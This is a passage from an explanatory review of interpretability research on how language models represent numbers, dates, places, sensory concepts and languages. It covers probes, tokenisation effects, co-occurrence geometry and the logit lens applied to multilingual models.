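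They also built a probe from sine waves and tested it on numbers in ordinary sentences. In most layers of the six models tested, it identified numbers it had not seen in training with over 90% accuracy. A probe trained on one middle layer also worked on the other middle layers. The researchers describe the representations as broadly interchangeable, but they transferred the probe between layers of the same model. The evidence for similarity across model families is that their embeddings have matching structure.

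The waves also affect the models' answers. When a model was about to give a wrong answer, the researchers pushed its activity towards the wave pattern for the right one. This corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and up to 42% of division errors. The method requires knowing the correct answer, so it isn't a practical way to fix errors.

### How a shared representation can reflect written text

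Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Convergent Evolution* that separately trained models represent numbers similarly because of decimal notation, rather than because they have discovered the structure of numbers themselves. The strongest periods are 2, 5 and 10, in models from GPT-2 to Llama 4 and even in word embeddings that predate transformers. These periods fit decimal notation, where the last digit shows whether a number is even or a multiple of 5, but not whether it is a multiple of 3, which is just as much a fact about the number.

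Fu and colleagues trained a transformer with 300 million parameters on web text and probed its number embeddings for the remainder after division by various numbers. On a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect), the probes scored 96 for division by 2, 85 for 10, 64 for 5, 35 for 4, and close to 0 for 3, 7 and 9.

The same periods appear in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. When the researchers replaced every number in the text with one drawn at random according to these frequencies, the trained embeddings still had the waves, but the probes did no better than chance. Matching periods are therefore weak evidence that two models have learned the same thing about numbers. The accurate probes of Štefánik and colleagues are better evidence, because probes could not be accurate on embeddings that reflected only how often each number occurs.

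Fu and colleagues tested whether the periods depend on notation by training models only on addition, in different bases. Probes were perfect for periods 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and for 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. In base 16, the waves had arbitrary periods and the probes stayed at chance. These models had read no ordinary text, but the result shows that changing the notation can change how a model represents the same quantities.

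All the models can share a representation that still depends on how people write numbers, because they all learn from decimal text. Comparing the models cannot reveal a distortion they share. Similarly, two classifiers trained on the same hobbyists' photographs could both associate robins with snow, and comparing them would not reveal the bias.

Whether the decimal encoding counts as a distortion depends on what it is compared with. Quantities have no preferred base, but a model has to write numbers in decimal digits. Levy and Geva suggest that encoding digits separately also protects against noise. An error of 1% in the value 120 would turn it into 121, but an error of 1% in each digit would be too small to change any of them.

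The architecture and optimiser also affect the embeddings. Fu and colleagues found that the LSTM, an older recurrent design, had even stronger waves than the transformer when trained on the same text, but probes of its embeddings scored near chance. Adding residual connections helped the LSTM learn embeddings that the probes could read. Changing the transformer's optimiser from Muon to AdamW lowered its score for division by 10 from 85 to 72.

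Training text can also bias models towards certain digits. *Benford's Curse* (2025) reports that six open models favoured small digits on tasks whose correct answers contained every digit equally often, and links this to the excess of small digits in training data. Unlike the decimal periods, this bias comes from the content of the text rather than the notation.

### How tokenisers split numbers

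Tokenisers can add their own distortions. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1, which groups digits in threes from the left and so splits 1000000 into 100, 000 and 0. In 1234 + 567, it splits 1234 into 123 and 4 but keeps 567 whole, so the token 123 counts tens while 567 counts ones. Grouping from the right splits 1234 into 1 and 234, so 234 and 567 both count ones. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier findings that grouping from the right improves arithmetic with whole numbers by up to 20%.

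Other models use one token per digit. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists the Qwen models and early versions of Llama among them, and cites controlled experiments in which this consistently improved arithmetic.

One reason may be that tokenisation changes what a model must write as well as what it reads. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small transformers to add three-digit numbers, with the units digit written first. They separately varied whether the models read whole numbers or digits and whether they wrote whole numbers or digits. Models that wrote one digit at a time learned faster and more reliably, whichever form they read.

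The output format also changed the representations. In models that wrote the answer digit by digit, probes applied just before the answer began could decode only the units digit, with accuracy near chance for the tens and hundreds. In models that wrote the whole answer as one token, probes could decode all three digits by the last layer. When a probe fails to find a digit, the reason may therefore be only that the digit isn't needed yet.

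The form of the input still had some effect. Among models that output whole numbers, the best with digit inputs reached 98.9% accuracy and the best with whole-number inputs reached 85.3%.

Differences in tokenisation make models harder to compare. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025. Only about 10% reported how the models tokenised numbers, and 69% compared models with different tokenisation without mentioning the difference.

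### Fine-tuning and dedicated encodings

Further training can correct some of the errors without a change to the tokeniser. Yuchi and colleagues raised average accuracy from 57% to 92% by fine-tuning models to compare numbers in ordinary and scientific notation. Adding a reward for internal states from which a probe could read the right answer raised the average to 95%, although Llama 3.1 8B did slightly worse. The researchers tested the models on the same kind of synthetic question used in training, so the gain may not extend to other numerical tasks.

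A more radical remedy is to stop giving the model digits. xVal represents every number with the same token, scaled by the number's value, which makes magnitude explicit but loses exact digits. FoNE encodes numbers with sine waves like those that language models learn. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) introduces BitTokens, which puts a number's binary form into a single token, and compares all three encodings on its own benchmark. On the arithmetic tasks, higher scores mean that answers are closer to the correct values.

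| Task | Subword tokens | One token per digit | xVal | FoNE | BitTokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, exact answers | 92.7% | 95.5% | 0% | 57.4% | 99.8% |
| Addition | 0.954 | 0.974 | 0.092 | 0.809 | 0.989 |
| Multiplication | 0.450 | 0.893 | 0.094 | 0.300 | 0.991 |
| Division | 0.522 | 0.681 | 0.093 | 0.275 | 0.989 |
| Perplexity on web text | 74.8 | 64.2 | 102.6 | 79.8 | 48.8 |

BitTokens scored highest on every arithmetic task and had the lowest perplexity. FoNE did worse than ordinary digits, so building in the kind of wave that models learn from text does not guarantee better arithmetic.

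An encoding based on value suits digits that stand for a quantity, but it is less suitable for a telephone number, where a leading zero matters and size means nothing. A model that used such an encoding would still need some way to tell quantities from other strings of digits.

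## Calendars, maps and sensory concepts learned from text

A string of digits shows roughly how large a number is, but the spelling of "March" and "April" doesn't show that the months are adjacent, and the spelling of "Lisbon" doesn't indicate the city's latitude. A language model that represents such names in the right arrangement must have inferred it from the way people write. Names for times and places therefore show how much structure a model can learn from text. Words for colours, smells and movements can be used to test what text leaves out, since people learn about these largely through their senses and bodies.

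### Circles, curves and maps

A language model's representations of the twelve months lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order, when plotted along their two directions of greatest variation. Representations of historical years lie on an open curve that oscillates in further dimensions. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found both shapes in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, and in simple word embeddings trained on Wikipedia.

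Llama-2 models' internal representations of places form something like a map. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave the models the names of 39,585 places, one at a time, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the residual stream at the last token of each name. They did the same with dates. The table gives R² for names held out from the probes' training. R² is the share of the variance in the true positions or dates that the probes explained.

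| What the probe predicted | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Position of places worldwide | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Position of places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Position of places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Publication date of news headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 |

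Probes with an extra nonlinear layer did little better. The scores were much higher than earlier results suggested. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) had tested smaller models and found average errors of 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres, which is accurate enough to identify the continent but not the country. Word2Vec, which gives each word a single fixed vector based on the words that appear near it, often had the lowest error in those tests.

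A probe could score well even if the model had no map. If the model only had a separate feature for each country, the probe could learn each country's average latitude and longitude and predict that position for every place in the country. The geographic information would then be in the probe, which learned it from its training coordinates.

Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on every country except one, then tested them on places in the missing country. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random predictions score 0.5. For Llama-2 70B, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the probe had seen no places in the country. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction relative to others but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this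 weak evidence that the model has geographical features of its own, because groups of countries, such as continents, could produce a similar result.

Gurnee and Tegmark also found a single unit in Llama-2 7B whose activity followed the release dates of songs, films and books. When they held this unit at different values, the model changed the decade it predicted for a famous song, film and book. The model therefore uses at least some of the information the probes find. They conjecture that such features belong to a larger model of the world, but do not claim to have shown it.

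### How co-occurrence produces a circle

Karkada and colleagues explain these shapes by starting with word embeddings, which learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j appear together, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be their individual frequencies. The association between the two words is

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

The association between two words is 0 if they appear together as often as chance predicts, 1 if they do so three times as often, and −2 if they never do. To a good approximation, training a word-embedding model finds vectors whose dot products reproduce M, the table of these associations.

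The main assumption is that the association between two months depends only on the interval between them. January and March should then be as closely associated as May and July. Counts of word pairs in 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia text fit this assumption well.

A made-up example with four seasons shows why this leads to a circle. Give each season an association of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours and 0.2 with its opposite:

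| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The principal components of the embeddings come from the table's eigenvectors, the patterns that are only rescaled when multiplied by the table. One is (1, 0, −1, 0). The first row gives 1 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.8, and all four rows give (0.8, 0, −0.8, 0), which is 0.8 times the original. The pattern (0, 1, 0, −1) is also multiplied by 0.8. These two patterns are the cosine and sine of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°.

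Scaling each pattern to length 1 and multiplying it by the square root of 0.8 gives the coordinates of the seasons. Winter is at (0.63, 0), spring at (0, 0.63), summer at (−0.63, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.63), so they lie on a circle in calendar order. A third pattern, (1, −1, 1, −1), has the smaller factor 0.2 and moves winter and summer slightly above the plane of the circle and spring and autumn slightly below it. Subtracting the average vector removes the constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1).

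The argument works for any number of words because each row of the table is the previous row shifted by one place. Shifting a wave around a circle produces a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, so multiplying the table by a wave returns a wave of that frequency. The principal components of the twelve months are therefore sines and cosines. Networks trained on modular addition also place numbers on circles, but they need the waves to calculate their answers. For the months, the co-occurrence statistics are enough to produce the circle, however the model uses them.

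How round the circle looks depends on the sizes of the waves. On Wikipedia, the association between months falls off roughly exponentially as the interval grows. If a year has length 2 and σ measures how slowly the association fades, the variance in each component of the nth pair is proportional to

aₙ² = 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)

where n is the number of cycles per year. This formula is exact in the limit of many evenly spaced words. Taking σ = 1 gives 2/(1 + π²), or 0.184, for the first pair and 2/(1 + 4π²), or 0.049, for the second. The first pair therefore carries about 3.7 times as much variance as the second. A more exact formula for twelve months reduces the ratio to about 3.5, and the first pair then accounts for about 61% of all the variance. A two-dimensional plot shows the circle, and a third dimension bends it into the shape of a saddle.

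Years do not wrap around, so their waves have fractional frequencies and the curve stays open. Places vary in two dimensions, and the strongest components change slowly across the map. A linear probe can recover a date or a coordinate by adding up these waves, just as a sum of sines can approximate a straight line. Using more components makes the estimate more accurate. In the limit that Karkada and colleagues derive, halving the squared error takes about twice as many components for a timeline and four times as many for a map.

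The proofs cover only word embeddings. For language models, the evidence is that the predicted shapes match those in Gemma 2. Real text also violates one simplifying assumption, that M has no negative eigenvalues. The formula predicts the relative sizes of the waves better than their absolute sizes.

### The circle without pairs of months

The model can learn the circle without using how often two months appear together, as in "from March to April", though that would be the simplest explanation. Karkada and colleagues took the table M, built from Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 25,000 words, and changed only the associations between months, setting each to zero as if months appeared together only by chance. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months on a circle in the right order.

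The information must have come from other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues describe this with a hidden variable t, the time of year, which changes how likely each word is:

P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ))

Here tᵢ is the season in which word i is most common, and g is highest at zero and declines on either side. If words are otherwise independent, averaging over the year gives an association that depends only on tᵢ − tⱼ. The symmetry assumed in the first explanation now follows from the seasons' effect on what people write.

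This also explains why the circle remains after the editing. The seasonal pattern grows stronger with the number of seasonal words, and the editing changed only the 144 entries for pairs of months. Vectors with as many dimensions as there are words could have reproduced the edited entries, but the model's 1,000 dimensions can represent only the strongest patterns, including the time of year.

In a smaller test, the researchers kept only the months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with no associations between months, and the circle reappeared. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months were no longer in order. A model may therefore still learn a relation after the sentences that state it directly are removed, because many other words provide indirect evidence of it.

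### A model of the world or of writing about it

Gurnee and Tegmark take the maps and timelines as evidence that language models learn coherent representations of the real world rather than a large collection of superficial statistics. The opposing interpretation is that the models have learned which words occur together, and that the names of nearby places occur with similar words because those places share a climate, a language and a history.

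The hidden-variable account makes the contrast less sharp. The statistics of the text have a circular structure because the year does, and a model that compresses them also recovers the time of year. A match between the model's representation and the calendar or the map therefore doesn't show which of the two readings is right. Cases where the writing differs from the world are more informative.

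Karkada and colleagues found several distortions in representations learned from text. The curve of historical years in their word embeddings has kinks at the two world wars, which they attribute to the large number of Wikipedia articles about those wars. Real years are evenly spaced, so the curve reflects the training data but distorts the calendar. "May" lies off the circle of months because it is also a verb. Gemma 2 has the same problem when given the word alone, but the error fades in later layers when the prompt makes clear that the word is a month.

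The tokeniser also affects the representations. Gemma 2 splits years into single digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have unusually similar representations. For the American states, the strongest component in Gemma 2 mainly separated two-token names, such as West Virginia and New York, from the rest, and the researchers had to set it aside to see the geography.

### Maps in fixed word vectors

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested more directly how much of the map is available without processing the name in context. He repeated two of Gurnee and Tegmark's analyses with fixed word vectors in place of a language model's activity, representing each place or person by averaging the vectors for the words in its name. These averages explained 50% to 59% of the variance in places' coordinates and 42% to 57% of the variance in years of death.

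Llama-2 did much better than the fixed vectors, but mostly because it put places in the right country and people in the right century. Neither the fixed vectors nor the language models ordered items well within a country or a century. We would expect this if the models had mostly learned richer word associations, since places in the same country are associated with much the same vocabulary. A detailed map would also have to order the places within each country.

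Part of the remaining gap came from ambiguity, because an average of word vectors cannot distinguish two people who share a name. Barenholtz therefore tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which are also fixed but each refer to one place or person. On the items that had them, these vectors matched the language model Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama-2 7B on years of death.

These results show that decoding a location is weak evidence of a model that goes beyond word associations. They do not challenge the evidence from Gurnee and Tegmark's interventions, as Barenholtz acknowledges. Alternatively, one could conclude that word vectors also contain a rough map, and that a map does not require complicated processing. The disagreement is then partly about whether a structure inferred from word associations can count as a representation of the world.

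Whatever one's answer, a probe's score needs a baseline. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes placing it between a floor, which is the best score possible from some simple part of the input, and a ceiling, which is the best score possible from the whole input. The share of the gap that the probe covers is

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A score of 0.6 covers only a quarter of the gap between a floor of 0.5 and a ceiling of 0.9. Garg applied a floor based on the input text alone to four well-known probing studies, including the one on geography. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the input text largely explained others.

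### How often people mention a fact

If a model represented facts purely as they are in the world, it would not matter how often people wrote about them. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found that it matters a great deal. They studied relations such as that between a country and its capital, or a musician and an instrument. For each relation, they tried to approximate the model's processing with a single linear formula,

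o ≈ Ws + b

where s is the representation of the subject, such as Miles Davis, and o is the representation from which the model produces its answer, "trumpet". They tested each formula with an intervention. They used it to change the subject's representation so that the model should answer "guitar", and counted how often the answer changed as intended.

This success rate correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times the subject and object appeared together in the training data. The correlation was weaker for counts of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Relations passed a 90% success rate at roughly 1,000 joint appearances in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo-1B. The researchers had copies of the OLMo models from different stages of training, and frequent relations had good linear formulas even in the early copies. The number of joint appearances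 therefore seems to matter more than the total length of training.

A model can learn facts that rarely appear in its training data. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, yet after seeing five examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars. The intervention succeeded only 44% of the time, so the model apparently stores this relation in a form that a single linear formula does not capture. A search only for linear structure would find the facts people write about most, much as a search based only on variance would find the common features in the small networks of Lampinen and colleagues.

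The link is strong enough to be used in reverse, to estimate how often words appeared in a model's training data. Merullo and colleagues trained a separate model on measurements from OLMo, then used it to make these estimates for GPT-J. The estimates were within a factor of ten of the actual frequency for 65% of the objects, compared with 31% for guessing the average.

The study is correlational because the researchers did not retrain a model after changing how often some facts appeared in the data. Frequent relations, many of which involve countries, may also be simpler in other ways. Even a system designed to learn about the world would need evidence, so it would learn more about subjects with better coverage. Coverage is a weaker explanation for the finding that facts a model has learned can lack a linear form.

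The accuracy of decoded locations also varies by region. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (2024) cites earlier evidence that models represent countries in the Global North more accurately, and reports that increasing model size does not remove the geographical bias that comes from the training data. *Geographic and Geopolitical Biases of Language Models* (Faisal and Anastasopoulos, 2022) finds that models' associations between countries match the physical map surprisingly well, but that this knowledge is unequal across languages.

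Some of the regional difference may come from the probes. Gurnee and Tegmark drew their places from English Wikipedia and kept only those whose pages had at least 5,000 views over three years. They note that the list favours English-speaking countries. A probe trained on it has more examples from those countries and could predict locations there better even if the model represented every region equally well.

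The evidence suggests that language models learn usable information about time and place, but that its accuracy and format depend on how much people write about each subject and what terms they use.

### Colour and pain in text

Language models also learn some perceptual structure from text. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) cites Abdou and colleagues (2021), who recovered aspects of human colour perception from models trained only on text. Later researchers found that language models arrange hues in a circle, as they do months. Karkada and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism could be responsible, though they measured only time and place.

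A colour wheel shows which hues are alike. Writers use the names of similar hues in similar contexts, so a model can learn these similarities from text alone. But the wheel doesn't link the word "red" to any particular light, and a model would need that link to name the colour of a patch in a photograph.

Word associations also distinguish pain from other states. Barenholtz used fixed word vectors to separate descriptions of pain from matched descriptions of fear, sadness, painless bodily sensations and other states. A randomly chosen pain sentence scored higher for pain than a randomly chosen control sentence 85% to 88% of the time. Other researchers had reported that language models' activity distinguishes pain in this way, but Barenholtz's comparison shows that vocabulary alone is enough to make much of the distinction.

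### Ratings of sensory and motor features

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared language models with people across a much wider range of concepts. The human ratings came from two existing datasets, the Glasgow norms, with 829 participants, and the Lancaster norms, with 3,500. The models rated the same words, about 4,442 in all. PolyU (2025), the Hong Kong university that led the study, lists the models as GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. Newer systems have since replaced all four.

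The ratings fall into three groups. Non-sensorimotor ratings cover properties such as how pleasant or concrete a concept is. Sensory ratings cover how much people experience it through sight, taste and the other senses, and motor ratings cover the parts of the body they use to act on it. Models and people were most similar on the non-sensorimotor ratings, less similar on the sensory ratings and only minimally similar on the motor ratings.

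To test whether the missing experience was responsible, Xu and colleagues compared models that had learned from images with models that had not. The models trained on images were more similar to people on features related to vision, as one would expect if images supply what text omits. But the commercial models also differed in size, text and later training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of images. Training the same model with and without images would isolate it better.

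An early version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), says that more sensory input might not bring a proportional improvement. It suggests that partial sensory input could be enough for a model to form humanlike concepts across most of human experience.

Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, welcome the work as a way to separate the contributions of language and sensory experience. On the view they describe, people normally acquire concepts both by seeing, tasting and grasping things and from patterns of words. Language models have only the patterns of words to learn from.

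### Whether the gap is in the answers

The "representations" that Xu and colleagues compared are profiles of the ratings that models gave in answer to questions, not patterns of internal activity. A model can encode a property and still report it badly, as the open models did when comparing numbers in scientific notation. Poor motor ratings therefore don't prove that a model's internal activity lacks information about movement.

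*The Grounding Gap* suggests that the result depends on what the models are asked. It repeats, with 21 language models, two experiments in which people listed properties of abstract concepts, a task that tends to bring out bodily sensations, emotions and social situations. It found a large and consistent gap between the models and people in how much their answers tied the concepts to such experience. But it also cites research in which language models could approximate people's ratings of emotional and sensorimotor properties.

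The same study used sparse autoencoders on Gemma models and found features related to sensation and movement, internal states and social life. Gemma therefore seems to encode some of the distinctions that models leave out when they list properties freely. This does not establish that the features match human experience in detail.

*Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study by Wu and colleagues in which fine-tuning models on part of the Lancaster norms substantially improved their ratings, perhaps by reorganising how the models represent meaning. The fine-tuning data were numerical human ratings, with no images or movement. The models may already have had much of the relevant information and learned to produce ratings from it, or the human ratings may have supplied new information that the models then extended to similar words. Probing the same models for sensory features before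 and after fine-tuning, with fixed word vectors as a baseline, would help distinguish these explanations.

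## English inside multilingual language models

The language of the training text is another possible source of bias. English made up 89.7% of the text that Llama-2 learned from, while German made up 0.17% and Chinese 0.13%. Llama-2 can still answer in German and Chinese. It might process each language separately, translate everything into English and back, or represent meanings in a form that all languages share. If it stores concepts in English terms, they may carry associations that speakers of other languages don't make.

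### The logit lens

The *logit lens*, which an online post by nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, shows which word an intermediate layer would produce if it were the last layer. A transformer normally predicts the next token by multiplying the final vector in the residual stream, h, by an *unembedding matrix* U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit:

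z = Uh

A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Vectors in the residual stream have the same number of dimensions in every layer, so researchers can apply the same formula to the vector from, say, layer 40 of 80 and see which tokens score highest.

Unlike a probe, the logit lens needs no training. A variant called the tuned lens trains an extra mapping for each layer so that the lens's output resembles the model's final prediction. The tuned lens is unsuitable for finding hidden English, because the mapping could learn to turn an English intermediate state into a Chinese answer.

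The logit lens shows only the parts of a vector that affect token scores. Information about the context, or about which language to use, may lie in directions that hardly affect these scores but that later layers use.

### English words in Llama-2's middle layers

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. One prompt, which contained no English, listed four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur" and a blank for the correct answer, 花. The researchers chose Chinese words that were single tokens and had single-token English translations, so they could compare the two words' probabilities directly. Other prompts asked the model to repeat a word or to fill in a word missing from a sentence.

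In the middle layers, the most likely word was "flower". The table shows the pattern for translation into Chinese in the largest model.

| Layers | Uncertainty about the next token | More likely version | Token energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | Neither | about 20% |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English | about 20% |
| 71–80 | low | Chinese | rises to 30% |

A random guess among the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary would have an uncertainty of about 15 bits, so the first half of the network gives almost no sign of the answer. *Token energy* measures how closely a vector h lies to the directions that affect the output:

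E(h)² = (average squared cosine between h and the tokens' rows of U) / (average squared cosine between those rows)

An average row of U would score about 100%. The middle layers score 20%, so most of the vector lies in directions the logit lens cannot detect. Wendler and colleagues therefore concluded that Llama-2 works in a "concept space" that is closer to English than to other languages, rather than in English itself.

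The pattern was similar in the smaller models, and for German, French and Russian. The main exception was repeating a Chinese word, where the Chinese version became likely as early as the English one. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. Wendler and colleagues suggest that English is less prominent when the vocabulary has a token for the non-English word. This can't be the whole explanation, because English still came first when the model translated into the same Chinese words.

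### Three explanations

If the model translates its input into English and works on the translation, its middle layers should show other signs of English, such as English word order. A model trained without English would have to work in a different language.

If the model works with shared concepts that lie closer to English than to other languages, the same internal features should respond to several languages. These shared features should also appear in a model trained without English, and English should become less prominent as its share of the training data falls.

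The logit lens itself may also favour English. It can only return tokens from the output vocabulary, and English tokens might score highly for any vector that represents a concept. In that case, methods that don't use the output vocabulary should show no special role for English.

An invented example shows why the logit lens cannot easily separate the effect of shared concepts from that of the vocabulary. Suppose that vectors have three coordinates, for the concept of a flower, the language and the context. In the second, negative values favour English and positive values favour Chinese. Let the output vector for "flower" be (2, −1, 0) and the one for 花 be (1, 2, 0). A middle layer holds the vector (3, 0, 5), which favours neither language. The scores are

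flower: 3 × 2 + 0 × (−1) + 5 × 0 = 6

花: 3 × 1 + 0 × 2 + 5 × 0 = 3

The softmax makes "flower" about 20 times as likely as 花, since e³ is about 20. If later layers change the vector to (3, 3, 0), the scores become 3 and 9, and 花 becomes far more likely. English led in the middle layers only because its output vector has a larger concept coordinate. In Wendler and colleagues' simplified sketch of Llama-2, English leads for the same reason.

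### Word order, steering and circuits

French puts most adjectives after the noun, so word order can help test whether a model composes an English sentence before producing a French one. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) describes a test in which models translated phrases such as the German for "the red apple" into French. Under the logit lens, the middle layers of Llama 3 8B favoured the English word "apple" over "red", which would come first in English. When the model translated from French into German, which puts the adjective first, they favoured "red". The predicted words were English, but they followed the word order of the target language. This counts against the idea that the model forms an English sentence and then translates it word by word.

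The researchers also copied activity from one prompt into another. The receiving prompt asked for "green car" in French, so its answer should begin with "voiture" ("car"). The source prompt asked for "red chair" in Dutch, so its answer should begin with "rode" ("red"). In Llama 3 8B, copying activity from layer 14 changed the first word of the answer to "verte", French for "green", which changed only the word order. Copying from layer 17 produced "groene", Dutch for "green", and copying from layer 19 produced "rode". Word order, language and meaning are therefore at least partly separate inside the model. However, the effect on word order alone was generally modest, and negligible in one of the three models tested.

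*Separating Syntax from Language* also cites a steering experiment by Schut and colleagues (2025), in which injecting English representations into a model improved its performance. This result cannot be an artefact of the logit lens, because the intervention changes the model's later computation. The experiment shows that a model can use English representations, but not that it normally relies on them.

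Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced circuits, which are chains of features that influence one another, in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *LINGUAMAP* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as circuits that serve several languages, with English as the default internal representation. This fits the view that languages share a concept space in which English is privileged.

### Models trained on other mixtures of languages

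If English appears in the middle layers because of the training data, models trained on a different mixture should give different results. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) compared three models on 54 translation tasks in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* The table combines their results with those in *Separating Syntax from Language*.

| Model | Training data | Languages under the logit lens |
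|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | About 8% in languages other than English | Mostly English |
| Aya-23-8B | Balanced across languages | English strongest, with several others |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | Llama-2 with further training on Chinese | Mostly Chinese |
| Aya Expanse 8B | Mixture not public | English |
| mGPT 1.3B | Balanced across languages | No sign of English |

These results suggest that the training mixture matters, but each comparison has a weakness. Trinley and colleagues illustrate Aya-23's use of several languages with a translation from English into Chinese, so the English words could come from the prompt. Japanese tokens also became active, which they attribute to the relationship between the languages. Chinese-LLaMA-2 has about 20,000 more tokens in its vocabulary as well as extra Chinese training, so its preference for Chinese could come from its concepts or from its output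 vocabulary.

Models that show no English in their internal representations may also be less capable than those that do. mGPT is much smaller than the others. Tamo and colleagues found an English bias in Qwen-3-32B but not in Bloom-7.1B, which solved fewer than 1% of the problems in a multilingual mathematics test. Bloom may show no bias because it lacks the well-developed concepts that a stronger model has.

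### Shared features without English

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) avoided many of these problems by training their own models. They trained them on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and varied the share of English from 20% to 90%. They trained the tokeniser on equal amounts of each language, so it didn't change with the mixture. They also trained a model on only the other four languages.

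They looked for shared features with *cross-layer transcoders*. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder learns a dictionary of features, but it uses them to predict the outputs of the feed-forward blocks in the same layer and later ones. This lets researchers trace how a feature in one layer affects another. For each feature, they counted how often it was active in each language and calculated

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₅ log p₅) / log 5

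where p₁ to p₅ are the five languages' shares of the feature's activity. A feature active in only one language scores 0, one divided equally between two languages scores 0.43, and one active equally in all five scores 1.

In the 12-layer models, the scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output, whatever the share of English in the training data. The model trained without English had the same pattern, so a model does not need English to develop features that several languages share.

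Harrasse and colleagues call the shared space a property of the architecture, but this experiment varied the data and not the architecture. They found no such pattern in four-layer models, but those models were also trained on different text, a collection of translated stories, so the absence could reflect the text as well as the depth.

Still, as English's share of the training data grew, the overlap between its features and those of other languages rose from 77% to 84%. This comparison doesn't depend on the logit lens, so it is evidence that English is closer to the shared features for reasons other than the output vocabulary. But the other languages overlapped even more with one another, at 89%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they connect only through English.

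Researchers also look for a shared space by comparing hidden states directly. Tamo and colleagues gave models the same questions in English and five other languages, and found that cosine similarity between the versions was highest in the middle layers. This also suggests shared concepts, but large components common to all inputs, such as outlier dimensions, can raise cosine similarity even between unrelated texts.

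Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, measured this problem in three models trained on code. Randomly paired programs had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.74 in every layer. In one model, the absolute correlation between a programming language's apparent closeness to English and the length of the programs was as high as 0.96. After they subtracted the average vector and compared programs of similar length, no programming language was at the centre of the others. Python and Ruby worked best as a bridge from English descriptions to code, while many languages worked about equally well as a bridge between two other programming languages. Whether a language looks like a pivot can therefore depend on which connection researchers measure.

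### Agents that translate into English

A model can also translate into English openly, in its output. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram, 2026) studied this in agents, models that choose a series of actions to complete a task. The agents could call tools named Search, Calc, Translate and Summarize before ending with Finish. No tool ran, so the study measured only the agents' written plans.

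Even when the prompt was in Hindi, Tamil or Odia, about 99% of the characters in the agents' written reasoning came from the basic set used for English. To test the role of translation, the researchers gave four models the same tasks in many languages and scored the similarity of their actions across languages from 0 to 1. In one condition they removed the Translate tool, and in another they required the agent to use it first on every non-English task.

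Removing the tool seemed to increase agreement in all four models. But it also made the plans shorter, and short plans are more likely to match by chance. For example, every complete plan ends with Finish, so two plans that share only that action match on half their actions if each has two, but on only a fifth if each has five. The researchers therefore adjusted the results to compare plans with the same distribution of lengths.

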